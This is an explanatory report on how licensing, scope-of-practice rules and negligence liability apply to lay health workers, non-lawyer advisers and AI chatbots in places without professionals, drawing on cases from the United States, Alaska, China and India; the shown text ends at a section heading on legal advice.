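# Liability and scope of practice for AI advice where no professional is available

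## Why does the law restrict who may give advice, and what changes where no professional can be reached?

Most legal systems let anyone talk about illness, rent or crops in general terms, but reserve some kinds of personal advice for licence holders. For example, a doctor may tell a particular patient what is wrong and which drug to take, and a lawyer may tell a particular client which defence to plead. If bad advice harms someone, negligence law determines whether the adviser has to pay. Both sets of rules are based on the assumption that a professional can be reached.

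Much of the world has no professional within reach, and people turn to a neighbour, a shopkeeper, a village health worker with a few months' training or, increasingly, software. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people a day ask its chatbot, ChatGPT, about health. In the United States, more than 580,000 health messages a week came from places over half an hour's drive from a general hospital (a mild threshold for remoteness), and seven in ten health conversations took place outside clinic hours. These are the company's own counts, from a document that also lobbies the US drug regulator, and they measure demand but not what happened to the people who asked.

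Governments have already let lay advisers, people without the full professional qualification, treat fevers, help with court papers and recommend sprays. Each time, they had to decide how far to relax the ordinary rules.

### Licences and the acts they reserve

A licence is permission from the state, or from a body acting for it, to do work that other people may not do. The U.S. Supreme Court gave a classic American statement of the reasoning behind licensing in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889). Dent had practised medicine in Newburg since 1876, with a diploma from a college in Cincinnati. In 1882 West Virginia began to require a certificate from its Board of Health, which a doctor could get with a degree from a reputable college, ten years of continuous practice in the state, or an examination. The Board did not consider Dent's college reputable, and he had practised for only six years. A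 jury found him guilty of practising without the certificate, and the court fined him $50.

Dent's lawyer argued that the state had destroyed his client's established livelihood and left him subject to an arbitrary board. Justice Field, writing for the Court, replied that anyone may need a physician but "comparatively few can judge of the qualifications of learning and skill" that a physician has. Patients have to rely on the licence instead. The state may therefore bar people without one from practising, as long as its requirements are appropriate to the profession and a candidate can meet them by reasonable study.

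The argument for licensing is that customers cannot judge an adviser's competence for themselves, and it applies equally to a tenant with a court summons. It is weaker where excluding unlicensed advisers leaves a patient with no one to turn to. Even the West Virginia statute made exceptions. It let practitioners with ten years' experience continue without a degree, and it allowed a doctor from another state to come in to treat a single case.

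A professional licence usually permits only certain acts, which make up its holder's scope of practice. In the United States, this scope differs from state to state and depends increasingly on state statutes and the rules of licensing bodies, according to the American Medical Association's (AMA) *Scope of Practice*. The AMA is a party to the disputes it describes. It campaigns against what it calls "scope creep", the spread of medical tasks to other occupations, and its members have a financial interest in preventing this as well as patients to protect.

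Anyone who does reserved work without the licence commits unauthorised practice, and the offence is broad because the professions are defined broadly. The New York State Education Department's *Article 131* defines practising medicine as "diagnosing, treating, operating or prescribing" for any human disease, injury or physical condition. Read literally, that would cover a neighbour who names an illness and recommends a tablet, so the law's actual reach depends largely on exceptions and on prosecutors' restraint. In 1882, West Virginia's penalty was a fine of up to $500, up to a year in the county jail, or both. New York now treats the offence as a felony, and *N.Y. Education Law Section 6512*, as reproduced on the legal website Public.Law, extends it to people who aid or abet an unlicensed practitioner. Under a law like New York's, a charity that sent out untrained helpers to diagnose patients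 would need a statutory exception for itself as well as for the helpers.

### An ordinary negligence claim

Licensing rules apply before anyone is harmed, and negligence law applies afterwards. Suppose a doctor in a town clinic sees a child with a fever, diagnoses a cold and sends the family home. The child has bacterial meningitis and loses most of its hearing. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of the US Congress, sets out what the family would have to prove. The details vary by state and country, but common-law systems share the outline.

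The first element is a duty. Strangers owe each other little more than reasonable care not to cause injury. A doctor who takes on a patient must meet a stricter standard, the care and prudence that prevail in the medical community. The clinic's appointment book is usually enough to prove the doctor-patient relationship.

The court then measures the doctor against a required level of skill, called the standard of care. Judges traditionally based this standard on what other doctors customarily do. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, scholars and practitioners whose restatements of the law carry weight in US courts, moved away from relying on custom alone. The institute's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) explains that reasonable care now means the skill and knowledge that count as competent among similar clinicians in comparable circumstances, and that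 a jury may find a customary practice inadequate. Many courts will still rely heavily on prevailing practice for now. The words "comparable circumstances" matter for remote places because they allow a court to judge a nurse in a hut with no laboratory differently from a specialist in a teaching hospital.

A doctor who falls short of that standard is in breach. If a competent clinician would have checked for a stiff neck and referred the child the same day, a doctor who did neither has breached it. The family must then prove causation by showing that the hearing loss would not have happened without the doctor's mistake, and that the link between them is direct enough for the law to recognise, which usually means that the doctor could have foreseen such harm. If the infection had destroyed the child's hearing before the visit, the claim fails, however careless the doctor was.

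The last element is a type of loss that courts will compensate. Deafness easily qualifies, and damages can cover pain and suffering as well as bills. Courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims for purely financial loss, such as missed revenue.

The licence supports this claim at nearly every step. It identifies a person who took on the duty and places that person in a profession whose members can testify about competent care. In many countries it comes with insurance, by law or by custom, that can pay a judgment. It also allows a licensing board to act without a lawsuit, so the board can suspend a careless doctor even if no patient was harmed.

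Professionals can face trial for relying on software that makes a mistake, even when a negligence claim against its developer is dismissed. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) describes a recent American case, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, in which physicians relied on a cardiac screening program that cleared a young adult whose relatives had been born with heart defects. The patient died within weeks. The court let the claim against the physicians go to trial, on the argument that they should have questioned the result or reached the right answer themselves. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the licensing agreement left the final decision to the physicians and partly because the developer was not a "healthcare provider" under state law. If the patient had used the program alone at home, there would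 have been no physicians to sue. The developer could not have argued that physicians made the final decision, but it still would not have been a "healthcare provider".

### Who else may have to pay

Four further doctrines move the bill from one party to another, or cancel it.

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. The family of the deaf child could therefore sue the clinic without proving that its managers did anything wrong. An employer is usually not liable for what employees do outside the scope of their employment, so the written limits of a health worker's job can determine who pays as well as what the worker may do.

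Product liability lets an injured person recover damages from a commercial seller without proving carelessness, but they must show that the product was defective when sold and that the defect caused the injury. One justification, the Congressional Research Service notes, is that a business can usually bear the loss, or insure against it, better than an injured consumer can. Courts disagree about whether software is a product. Mello and Guha studied 51 judicial decisions on physical injuries involving software and found that claims tend to fail when the plaintiff cannot identify the specific design flaw behind an error.

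Indemnity is a promise by one party to pay claims made against another. It determines who pays the claimant without deciding who was at fault. A hospital and a developer might agree that the developer pays for errors in a model's output and the hospital pays for misuse. A state can make a similar promise to its health workers, and some countries go further and pay injured patients from a fund without establishing fault.

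Immunity, by contrast, blocks a claim that might otherwise succeed. It most often protects governments. In the United States, a person can sue the federal government over an employee's negligence only on the terms Congress set in the Federal Tort Claims Act. Where most doctors and farm advisers work for the state, such rules can matter more than negligence law.

### Three people with no professional to ask

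A child has had a fever for two days, and the nearest clinic is a day's journey away. At the clinic, a nurse or doctor would be responsible for a bad decision, and would have an employer and perhaps an insurer and a licensing board. At home, the parent can ask relatives or whoever sells medicines in the village, or use a phone. The seller may be liable in theory but is unlikely to have insurance or much money.

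Many parents are in this position. WHO's *Health workforce strategy & global governance processes* projects a worldwide shortage of 11 million health workers by 2030, up from the 10 million it projected in 2022. WHO's *Africa's health workforce expands but shortages, unemployment and migration intensify* (2026) reports that countries in the WHO African region have 46% of the health workers they need, while some 943,000 trained workers are unemployed. Parts of Africa therefore lack paid posts rather than trained people, which matters for any plan that needs clinicians to supervise from a distance. According to the same report, health workers in the region diagnose about 62% of cases correctly and treat only 40% of those appropriately, so roughly one patient in four gets both a correct diagnosis and appropriate treatment. Having a professional present ensures that someone can be held responsible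 for a decision, even though the decision may be a poor one.

The second case is a tenant in an American city who has been behind on the rent since losing a job and has a court date in ten days. A lawyer who missed a good defence would face a malpractice claim and the bar's disciplinary process. Courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss, but that would not block the claim, because protecting a client's financial interests is part of a lawyer's job. A tenant who has no lawyer and overlooks the defence has no one to hold liable. The judge may not advise the tenant, and a knowledgeable friend who recommends a particular plea risks a charge of unauthorised practice in many states.

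In eviction cases, 83% of landlords have a lawyer, compared with 4% of tenants, according to National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel figures cited in *A Descriptive Analysis of Tenant Right to Counsel Law and Praxis 2017–2024* (Benfer, Hepburn and colleagues, 2025). The paper puts the number of American renters at risk of eviction each year at about 7.6 million. Tenants with lawyers do better in court. Simple comparisons may mislead because stronger cases may attract lawyers, but randomised studies, which avoid that problem, have mostly found the same thing. Public money has begun to narrow the gap in representation in some places. *No Right to Counsel* (von Geldern and Martin, 2026) counts 25 jurisdictions that have recently authorised programmes of legal help for tenants facing eviction, though millions of people in the country still go to court without a lawyer.

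The third is a farmer who doesn't know how much pesticide to mix. The usual adviser would be an extension officer, a field worker who advises farmers and is often employed by the government. A claim over a wrong dose would therefore tend to be brought against a ministry and be subject to any immunity the ministry has. The kind of harm also matters. Too strong a mix may poison a farmhand or scorch the crop, which courts recognise as injuries, while too weak a mix leaves the pest alive and the harvest poor, which a court may regard as lost revenue rather than injury.

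Most countries have one extension agent for every 1,000 to 2,000 farmers, according to the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?*. Nigeria has far fewer. Africa Sustainability Matters' *Nigeria’s digital agriculture push aims to transform extension services* cites a national count of one officer for every 6,446 farming households in 2024, compared with an international recommendation of one for every 800 to 1,000. A farmer who can't reach an officer can still turn to the shop that sold the product or the company that made it, and a misleading label may support a claim against the manufacturer. This gives the farmer more recourse than the parent or the tenant has. But a claim based on the label doesn't help if the label was right and the wrong dose came from another source, such as a farming chatbot. One such chatbot, from the non-profit Digital Green, has reached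 460,000 farmers and extension workers in five countries.

In all three cases, there is at least a company behind a chatbot's advice, but it has usually tried to limit what it owes. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, people use the output at their own risk and agree not to treat it as a substitute for professional advice. OpenAI caps its liability at $100 or the user's fees over the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. Most disputes go to individual arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes disclaimers about legal advice as a way for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to shift liability to users. The cap applies only as far as local law allows, and it probably could not bind an injured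 child who never agreed to it. The parent faces a practical problem before any question of liability arises, because advice to consult a professional is useless when the nearest one is a day's journey away.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid anyone to build or offer AI tools that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". As worded, the ban does not apply to the parent who types a question into ChatGPT. But where local law reserves such advice for licensed professionals, a charity may not build a fever service for the parent's district on OpenAI's models unless it finds a clinician or persuades OpenAI to make an exception. Yet the charity is more likely than the parent to write a protocol, keep records and notice when children get worse. The ban may not cover the farmer's chatbot at all, if recommending a dose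 requires no licence.

### Four questions

Any arrangement for giving advice without a full professional has to settle four things:

1. Who authorised the adviser?
2. What may the adviser do?
3. Who supervises?
4. Who pays when the advice does harm?

Scope of practice, supervision and liability affect one another. A short list of permitted acts is easier to supervise, and an insurer can more easily price the harm it might cause. A ministry or company has more reason to supervise closely if it expects to pay for harm than if it is immune. For the doctor in the town clinic, a licensing board grants permission to practise, the medical licence sets the scope, the clinic and the board supervise, and an insurer or employer pays for harm. For the parent using a general-purpose chatbot, in most places no public body has authorised the advice, the company's policies and the model's training determine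 its scope, and the company supervises itself. If the company's terms hold, the family bears any loss above the first $100 or a year's fees.

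## How were village health workers authorised to treat patients, and who answered for their mistakes?

### Alaska's health aides

In a remote Alaskan village, the first person to examine a sick child is usually a community health aide, a local resident with a few months of training who works from a manual and reports to a clinician in a distant town. The Indian Health Service, the federal agency responsible for the health care of American Indians and Alaska Natives, traces the arrangement to a tuberculosis outbreak in the 1950s and 1960s, when villagers served as "chemotherapy aides" (*Community Health Aide Program*, 2024). Formal training and federal funding began in 1968. By 2021 the programme handled about 300,000 patient encounters a year (Tribal Self-Governance Advisory Committee, *Nationalization of the Community Health Aide Program (CHAP)*, 2021).

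Congress gave the programme its own section of the U.S. Code in 1992. The section requires the federal health secretary, acting through the Indian Health Service, to train and certify aides, supervise them closely and review their work. It also provides for teleconferencing in or near the village clinics, so Congress expected the supervisor to be elsewhere. The full text on FindLaw does not define "close supervision" or, except in dentistry, list what an aide may do.

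A certification board decides those details. The Indian Health Service dates the board to 1998 and counted 489 certified aides in 2016. Federal officials run the board with representatives of tribal health organisations, and its certificate does for an aide roughly what a state licence does for a nurse. The certificate lasts two years. An aide cannot open a private practice and must work for the Indian Health Service, a tribe or a tribal health programme, under the day-to-day direction of named people.

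The certificate has five levels. Each level adds new acts to those permitted at the level below, so an aide's scope of practice grows with training. The table combines the advisory committee's summary of that scope with the Indian Health Service's requirements for field practice.

| Level | Main acts added | Field practice required |
|---|---|---|
| Aide I | Physical examinations, vital signs, basic laboratory samples | 200 hours and 20 patient encounters |
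| Aide II | Acute care, medication management, wound care | 200 hours and 60 encounters |
| Aide III | Prenatal and newborn care, family planning, adolescent health | 200 hours and 60 encounters |
| Aide IV | Chronic illness, clinical management, emergency care | 200 hours and 60 encounters |
| Practitioner | Leading a team and mentoring other aides | 30 supervised hours and 15 encounters as the main provider |

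The Yukon-Kuskokwim Health Corporation (YKHC), a tribal organisation in south-western Alaska, trains more aides than anyone else in the state. According to YKHC's *Community Health Aide Training*, applicants need eighth-grade reading and mathematics, roughly the level of a 13-year-old, and a course in emergency care. They then attend four classroom and clinical sessions of four or five weeks each, ideally within two years, and work in the village between sessions. To renew the certificate, an aide needs 48 credits of continuing education.

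### Inside a village consultation

The manual is a protocol whose steps the Indian Health Service requires aides to follow. An aide uses it to take the patient's history, measures vital signs, asks further questions based on the complaint, and carries out the examination the manual prescribes. The aide then compares the findings with a chart to reach an assessment. The plan for that assessment covers medicine, advice to the patient and whether to report to a clinician.

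Standing orders let an aide treat certain conditions, depending on the aide's level, without reporting first. For other conditions the aide contacts a provider in Bethel, the regional centre, often sending photographs or video from a telemedicine cart. Each instructor also makes three to six trips a year to the villages to evaluate aides in person.

The Indian Health Service states in a slide presentation that aides make "assessments, not diagnoses" and dispense medicine without prescribing it. This wording avoids saying that aides diagnose or prescribe, which state laws commonly reserve for doctors. But another slide in the same presentation lists diagnosis among an aide's tasks, and an aide who decides that a child has an ear infection and hands over an antibiotic comes very close to both diagnosing and prescribing. The Southern Plains Tribal Health Board's *CHAP Informational Booklet*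 (2025), written for tribes that are bringing the model to other states, describes aides as extensions of their supervising clinicians. That description fits cases that aides report to a clinician better than cases they treat under standing orders.

### Who pays when an Alaskan aide is wrong

An aide who harms a patient through carelessness at work cannot be sued personally. Tribal organisations run much of Alaska's Native health system under contracts with the federal government, and the U.S. Code's *Tribal organizations and Indian contractors deemed part of Public Health Service* treats them and their employees as part of a federal agency while they carry out those contracts. The family must instead claim against the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act.

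The Indian Health Service's *The Federal Tort Claims Act* sets out the procedure. The family has two years from the injury, or from learning of it, to file an administrative claim with the federal health department. It can go to court once the department refuses the claim or six months pass without a resolution. The court then decides whether there was negligence under the law of the state where the treatment took place. The family still has to prove each element of an ordinary malpractice claim, but it does not need the aide to have money or insurance.

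According to the Indian Health Service, the critical factor for this cover is whether the agency or the tribal programme had the right to control or supervise the activity at the time. Independent contractors generally fall outside the Act and need their own insurance. In *Sisto v. United States*, the Ninth Circuit (2021) refused to let a family sue the United States over a doctor at a tribal hospital, because an outside staffing company employed the doctor.

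The limits of an aide's job also matter, and they differ from the limits in the manual. Courts ask whether the employee was doing the kind of work the job involved, at the expected time or place, and for the employer's benefit. An aide who misread the manual while treating a patient at the clinic would probably pass that test, but one who treated a neighbour privately for money might not. The advisory committee writes more cautiously that the cover "should extend" to certified aides who stay within their scope of practice.

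Nobody can promise liability cover in advance, because government lawyers and then the courts decide it case by case. The Indian Health Service describes one order in which a judge denied cover for treating a patient because the tribe's contract did not provide for non-emergency care of people who were not entitled to the agency's services.

### A feverish child at St. Mary's

In January 2007, a mother took her 14-month-old son, who had a fever and a painful abscess, to the clinic in the Alaskan village of St. Mary's. A physician assistant, a licensed clinician with less training than a doctor, prescribed an antibiotic and warm compresses and sent the boy home (*Afcan et al v. United States of America*, U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska, 2011).

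That evening the boy was back with a temperature of 105.6°F (about 41°C) and a pulse of 206. The health aide on call, who had about 20 years' experience, fetched the physician assistant from his quarters nearby and wrote the only notes of the visit. Medicine brought the fever down, and the family went home again. The physician assistant did not telephone the paediatrician in Bethel. The aide wrote "follow-up tomorrow" in the record, but the mother never saw the note and understood that she should return if the fever rose. The fever did not rise because the boy was taking two fever-reducing drugs.

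Four days after the first visit, a different physician assistant saw at once that the boy was extremely ill and called Bethel. By the next morning the boy was in septic shock in an Anchorage hospital, where doctors kept him in an induced coma for 12 days.

The judge found that the first physician assistant should have cut open and drained the abscess by the second visit, and that this failure caused the sepsis. The United States had to pay $233,939. The award did not cover the boy's later developmental problems, because the judge was not persuaded that the infection had caused them. The judge also rejected the government's argument that the mother was partly to blame for waiting, because nobody had given her clear instructions.

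The judge did not find the aide negligent, though her note was one of the points where the system failed. YKHC's own guidelines called draining the standard procedure for an abscess, with exceptions, but no physician testified that they amounted to the standard of care, and the judge relied on an expert witness instead. YKHC's *Community Health Aide Program (CHAP)* says that the aides' manual provides guidelines on the standard of care. A court might accept that, but the Afcan judgment suggests that a protocol is evidence of what competent care is, though not conclusive evidence.

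Few other claims are publicly documented. *Kiyuklook v. United States* (2024), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska, concerned a child's treatment by several providers, including four named health aides. The government filed a motion arguing that the family had not established any breach by the aides. The family did not oppose it, and the judge ended that part of the case. Two cases are too few to show how often aides cause harm, and no published count of federal claims seems to separate aides from doctors and nurses. Claims that the government settles before a lawsuit leave no judgment, and because the United States is the only defendant, a search by defendant would not find the aides.

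There is also little research on the quality of their care. *Innovative Primary Care Delivery in Rural Alaska* (Golnick, Asay and Provost, 2012) reviewed about 272,000 outpatient visits to aides between October 2004 and September 2006. About two thirds of the records had a diagnostic code, and sore throats, respiratory infections and ear infections were among the most common diagnoses. The study shows that aides do the work of a general practice, but it had no comparison group and did not test whether the aides' assessments were right.

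### The dispute over dental therapists

The programme's most serious legal challenge concerned dental health aide therapists, who fill cavities and pull teeth after two calendar years of training, much less than a dentist's. The first therapists received certificates in 2005. In 2006 the American Dental Association and Alaskan dentists sued in state court, arguing that the therapists were practising dentistry without a licence. The Alaska Superior Court ruled in 2007 that federal law authorised the therapists' work and overrode the state's licensing rules, and the parties then settled.

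The dentists got part of what they wanted from Congress. Under the statute, a therapist may extract an adult tooth only after consulting a licensed dentist who decides that the case is an emergency that pain relief and similar measures cannot resolve. Therapists may not perform any other oral surgery. When Congress let the Indian Health Service extend the aide programme beyond Alaska in 2010, it excluded therapists except where a tribe chooses to use them and state law allows it. The advisory committee counted fourteen states that allowed it by 2021. Elsewhere, a tribe may be able to license therapists under its own law.

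The evidence on the therapists is better than the evidence on the other aides. Kenneth Bolin audited the records of 640 procedures for *Assessment of Treatment Provided by Dental Health Aide Therapists in Alaska* (2008) and found no significant difference in complications between therapists and dentists. The study was a small pilot, and dentists may have taken the harder cases. *Dental Therapists Linked to Improved Dental Outcomes for Alaska Native Communities in the Yukon-Kuskokwim Delta* (Chi, Lenaker, Mancl and colleagues, 2018) used ten years of records and found fewer extractions and more preventive care in communities where therapists worked more days. Other differences between the communities could explain some of that.

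The rules for the national programme appear to reflect the fight. The Indian Health Service's *Community Health Aide Program*, a circular of November 2024, requires at least one physician, one dentist and one behavioural health clinician among the area representatives on the board that sets minimum standards. It also bars members from representing the interests of any professional association.

### China registered its village doctors afterwards

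China built a much larger workforce and regulated it far less by law. In the late 1960s the government began a national campaign for "barefoot doctors", farmers who typically trained for three to six months and kept farming. Their production brigade, the collective that organised village farming, chose them and paid them in the same work points it gave for farm labour. By the mid-1970s there were more than 1.5 million. Xiaoping Fang argues in *Barefoot Doctors and Western Medicine in China* (2012) that they did much to bring Western drugs into the villages, despite their reputation for herbs and acupuncture.

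The barefoot doctors' authority to treat patients came from the Communist Party and the brigade. China did not pass a comprehensive statute on doctors' licences until 1998, so medical practice was hardly reserved for licensed doctors. Staff at the commune's health centre trained the barefoot doctors and took their referrals. A family with a complaint could take it to the brigade, but the civil courts barely functioned for much of this period, and no useful record of claims survives. Death rates fell steeply, but it is hard to tell how much the barefoot doctors contributed because schooling, sanitation campaigns and vaccination were all expanding at the same time.

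The system lost its funding when China broke up the collectives around 1980. In 1985 the Ministry of Health dropped the name "barefoot doctor", and those who passed an examination became "village doctors". Most now lived on fees and profits from selling medicines, which gave them a reason to overprescribe.

China set a legal scope of practice for village doctors in 2003, when the State Council, its cabinet, issued regulations. A village doctor without a full medical qualification must register with the county health authority every five years and practise at a named village clinic. The regulations permit preventive care and general medical services, using drugs from a provincial list. A village doctor who exceeds the registered scope, or fails to refer a patient as required, risks a warning or suspension. People already in post could register if they had a medical school certificate, 20 years'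 continuous work in a village or a provincial training course. West Virginia had made a similar concession to experienced doctors in 1882. New entrants were supposed to hold a full or assistant doctor's qualification, with exceptions where no qualified candidate was available.

Rules on liability came later still. Under China's Tort Liability Law, in force from 2010, the medical institution pays for its staff's negligence. This vicarious liability works well for a hospital, but a village clinic may have only one doctor and few assets beyond its drugs. In 2015 the State Council's general office therefore encouraged counties to insure all their clinics together.

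Registration did not guarantee competence. Sylvia, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Tuberculosis Detection and the Challenges of Integrated Care in Rural China*, sent actors posing as patients with symptoms of tuberculosis to rural providers, who did not know which patients were actors. Village clinics managed 28% of the visits correctly, township health centres 38% and county hospitals 90%. A village doctor could manage a visit correctly just by referring the patient, as the 2003 regulations require when a case is beyond the doctor's ability.

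### India's volunteers, limited licence and unlicensed majority

India's largest group of official lay health workers provides very little treatment. Since 2005 the government has recruited about one Accredited Social Health Activist, or ASHA, for every 1,000 villagers, and there are now roughly a million. These local women encourage vaccination and hospital births and hand out a few basic medicines, such as paracetamol and rehydration salts. Programme guidelines define their role, and no licensing statute covers it. The government classes ASHAs as volunteers and pays them mainly by the task.

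ASHAs are volunteers, which complicates a claim because vicarious liability normally requires an employee. A family harmed by an ASHA's advice probably can't use India's consumer courts, which are cheaper than the civil courts. In *Indian Medical Association v. V.P. Shantha* (1995), the Supreme Court allowed patients to use consumer law against doctors but excluded services that a provider gives free to everyone. The family would probably have to bring an ordinary civil suit against the state and argue that it controlled the ASHA's work closely enough to be liable for it. There seems to be no systematic record of such suits.

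The National Medical Commission Act of 2019 provided for a role closer to that of a junior doctor. Section 32 lets the commission, which regulates the medical profession, grant people connected with modern medicine a limited licence to practise as a "Community Health Provider". Licence holders may prescribe specified medicines independently in primary and preventive care, but otherwise only under a registered doctor's supervision. There may be at most one limited licence for every three registered doctors. Parliament left the entry qualifications, permitted acts and length of the licence to regulations, which the commission had still not issued years after the Act passed. Without them, the licence has no practical effect. The Indian Medical Association, which represents doctors, called a national strike against the Act and said it would legalise quackery.

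Two states had already tried the idea. In 2001, Chhattisgarh created a three-year course whose graduates went on to staff rural health centres. *Which Doctor for Primary Health Care?* (Rao, Sundararaman, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2013) tested them with written cases and found them about as competent as fully qualified doctors in the same kind of post. Written cases measure knowledge, however, and clinicians often do less in practice than they know how to do. Assam created a similar diploma by state law in 2004. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that law invalid because only the national parliament could set standards for medical education, but it upheld a later state law that kept the diploma holders in work under a different title. The villages nearly lost their clinicians because the state had lacked the power to pass the first law, even though both laws covered the same people doing much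 the same job.

Most rural patients go first to informal providers rather than to any of these people. Informal providers have no medical qualification, charge small fees and often learned by assisting a doctor. Under the 2019 Act, unlicensed practice carries up to a year in prison, a fine of up to 500,000 rupees, or both. Local officials mostly tolerate it, since closing the informal practices would leave many villages with nobody to treat patients.

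When a patient does sue, the law is harsh on practitioners who worked outside their scope. In *Poonam Verma v. Ashwin Patel* (1996), a homeopath had treated a man's fever with conventional drugs, first for a viral infection and then for typhoid, and the man died. The Supreme Court held that a practitioner who prescribes in a system of medicine he is not qualified in is negligent by that fact alone, and it awarded the widow 300,000 rupees. Practising outside a permitted scope therefore breaks a licensing rule and can also prove the breach of duty that a family would otherwise need an expert to establish. But the practitioner has to pay the damages, and he may not be able to afford them.

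Another approach is to train informal providers without licensing them, and the best test of it took place in West Bengal. Das, Chowdhury, Hussam and Banerjee (2016), in *The Impact of Training Informal Health Care Providers in India*, recruited 304 providers and offered half, chosen at random, 72 training sessions over nine months. Actors then visited both groups, describing chest pain, breathing difficulty or a child at home with diarrhoea. Neither the providers nor their trainers knew which conditions the researchers would use. The training raised the rate of correct treatment by 7.9 percentage points, or about 14%, at a cost of $175 per trainee.

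The training did not reduce unnecessary medicines and antibiotics, which is unsurprising because the providers earned money from what they sold and no supervisor or drug list restricted them. Average attendance was only a little over half, so the result measures the effect of offering training and probably understates the effect on someone who came to every session. The trial did not change the legal position, so a trained informal provider still commits the same offence as an untrained one.

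### A fever under the international protocol

Most countries with village health workers have no equivalent of Alaska's federal cover and no doctor on the telephone, so they rely heavily on the protocol. *Task Shifting* (2008), general advice to governments from the World Health Organization (WHO), covers moving HIV care from doctors to nurses and from nurses to lay workers. It recommends that governments define each group's role in law or regulation, standardise the training, certify the workers and supervise them. It also advises against relying on unpaid volunteers for essential services. WHO has no power to license health workers, so a ministry has to adopt this advice before it can authorise anyone.

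WHO and the UN children's agency UNICEF produced a protocol for sick children, *Caring for the Sick Child in the Community* (2011). It covers children from two months to five years old and deals mainly with pneumonia, malaria and diarrhoea. A worker could use it for the child in the previous section who has had a fever for two days and lives a day's journey from a clinic. Suppose the child is 18 months old and lives in a malarial area.

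The worker asks how long the child has been ill and looks for danger signs, any one of which means urgent referral. These include convulsions, unusual sleepiness, inability to drink or feed, vomiting everything, a fever that has lasted seven days, and chest indrawing, in which the lower chest wall pulls inwards as the child breathes in. The worker also wraps a coloured strap around the child's upper arm and refers the child if the reading is red, which indicates severe malnutrition.

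This child has none of these signs, so the worker counts breaths for a full minute. The threshold for fast breathing is 50 breaths a minute under the age of one and 40 from then on. The count is 44, which the protocol classifies as pneumonia. A finger-prick test for malaria is positive. The worker gives two medicines:

- amoxicillin, an antibiotic, in 250 mg tablets: two tablets twice a day for five days;
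- artemether-lumefantrine, an antimalarial: one tablet twice a day for three days.

The child swallows the first doses in front of the worker. The parent repeats the instructions, learns which signs mean the child needs to go to the clinic at once, and brings the child back in three days. The child would get neither drug if the count were 38 and the test negative. If the count were still 44 but the child also had chest indrawing, the worker would give a first dose of the antibiotic and send the family on the day's journey to the clinic.

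The worker never has to diagnose the child as a doctor would. Each step calls for a count, a colour or a yes-or-no answer, and a supervisor can check the completed form afterwards. But the protocol misses whatever its designers left out. A stiff neck, which can point to meningitis, is not among the danger signs, so a child with early meningitis and no other sign would go home and depend on the parent noticing the drowsiness when it came.

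Trials of this approach go back decades. *Effect of Pneumonia Case Management on Mortality in Neonates, Infants, and Preschool Children* (Sazawal and Black, 2003) pooled community trials and found that deaths from all causes among children under five fell by 24%, and deaths from pneumonia by 36%. *Community Case Management of Fever Due to Malaria and Pneumonia in Children Under Five in Zambia* (Yeboah-Antwi, Pilingana, Macleod and colleagues, 2010) randomly assigned communities to two groups. Workers in the first group had malaria tests and amoxicillin. Workers in the second gave antimalarials for any fever and referred children with fast breathing. In the first group, 68% of children with pneumonia got prompt and appropriate treatment, compared with 13% in the second. Only 28% of feverish children in the first group received an antimalarial, compared with 99% in the second, so the test also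 prevented much needless treatment.

Reviews of the full package are less encouraging. Oliphant, Manda, Daniels and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated Community Case Management of Childhood Illness in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, found seven suitable studies. The programmes probably raised the share of sick children taken to an appropriate provider by 68%, but their effect on deaths of children under five was uncertain. The earlier trials tested one treatment with close attention from researchers, in places where children had little other access to antibiotics. A national programme has to supervise thousands of workers and keep them supplied, because workers who run out of amoxicillin cannot give the treatment, however accurate their protocol is.

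Almost no claims against workers who follow this protocol appear in the published literature. Serious errors may be rare, but it is equally possible that families in remote villages do not sue, and distance alone would explain much of the lack of claims.

### Is this second-class care?

Doctors' organisations have long objected that schemes like these give poor and rural people a lower standard of care and then make it permanent. A government that can send an aide for a fraction of a doctor's salary has less reason to train doctors and pay them to live in villages. India took this argument seriously at independence. The Bhore Committee, which planned the country's health system in 1946, recommended ending the shorter course that produced "licentiate" doctors, so that every patient would be treated by a fully trained doctor. At the time, licentiates made up well over half of India's registered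 doctors. A minority of the committee dissented because of the shortage of doctors.

The dissenters' objection had merit. After India closed the lower tier, fully trained doctors still settled mostly in the cities, and informal providers with no curriculum, register or scope of practice filled the villages. Banning doctors with less training does not produce more fully trained ones, and for many patients the realistic alternative to an aide is a drug seller.

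A narrow scope of practice can also do harm. *Community Case Management of Severe Pneumonia with Oral Amoxicillin in Children Aged 2–59 Months in Haripur District, Pakistan* (Bari, Sadruddin, Khan and colleagues, 2011) reports a cluster-randomised trial in which one group of village health workers treated children with chest indrawing at home. The other group gave one dose of an antibiotic and referred the child to a clinic or hospital, as the rules then required. Treatment failed in 9% of the children treated at home and 18% of those referred, so referral to better-qualified people did not give these children better results. The two groups received different antibiotics, which may explain part of the gap.

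Neither reply removes the worry that a stopgap will become permanent. Alaska's programme began as an emergency measure against tuberculosis and is still running more than half a century later. China required new village doctors to be fully qualified but exempted places that could not recruit qualified doctors, where the rule matters most. The American statute addresses the problem more directly in dentistry by forbidding the Indian Health Service to fill a vacant dentist's post with a dental therapist. Health ministries could adopt the same rule for doctors, though it would not oblige anyone to create new posts.

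Some patients can also have less chance of recovering compensation than others. The family from St. Mary's had the same claim against the United States as any federal doctor's patient, and the government had the money to pay it. A family that loses a child after an ASHA's bad advice has a doubtful claim against the state, and a family that relied on an informal provider may win a judgment that the provider cannot pay.

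## How were non-lawyers authorised to give legal advice, and what limits were set?

Lay legal advice is hard to supervise through complaints because clients may never discover a mistake. A tenant who loses a case, for example, rarely learns that a better defence was available, whereas a health aide's mistake usually shows in the patient. A further difficulty in the United States is that state supreme courts largely regulate the practice of law, so lawyers' former colleagues decide how much legal work other people may do.

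### Help from a fellow prisoner

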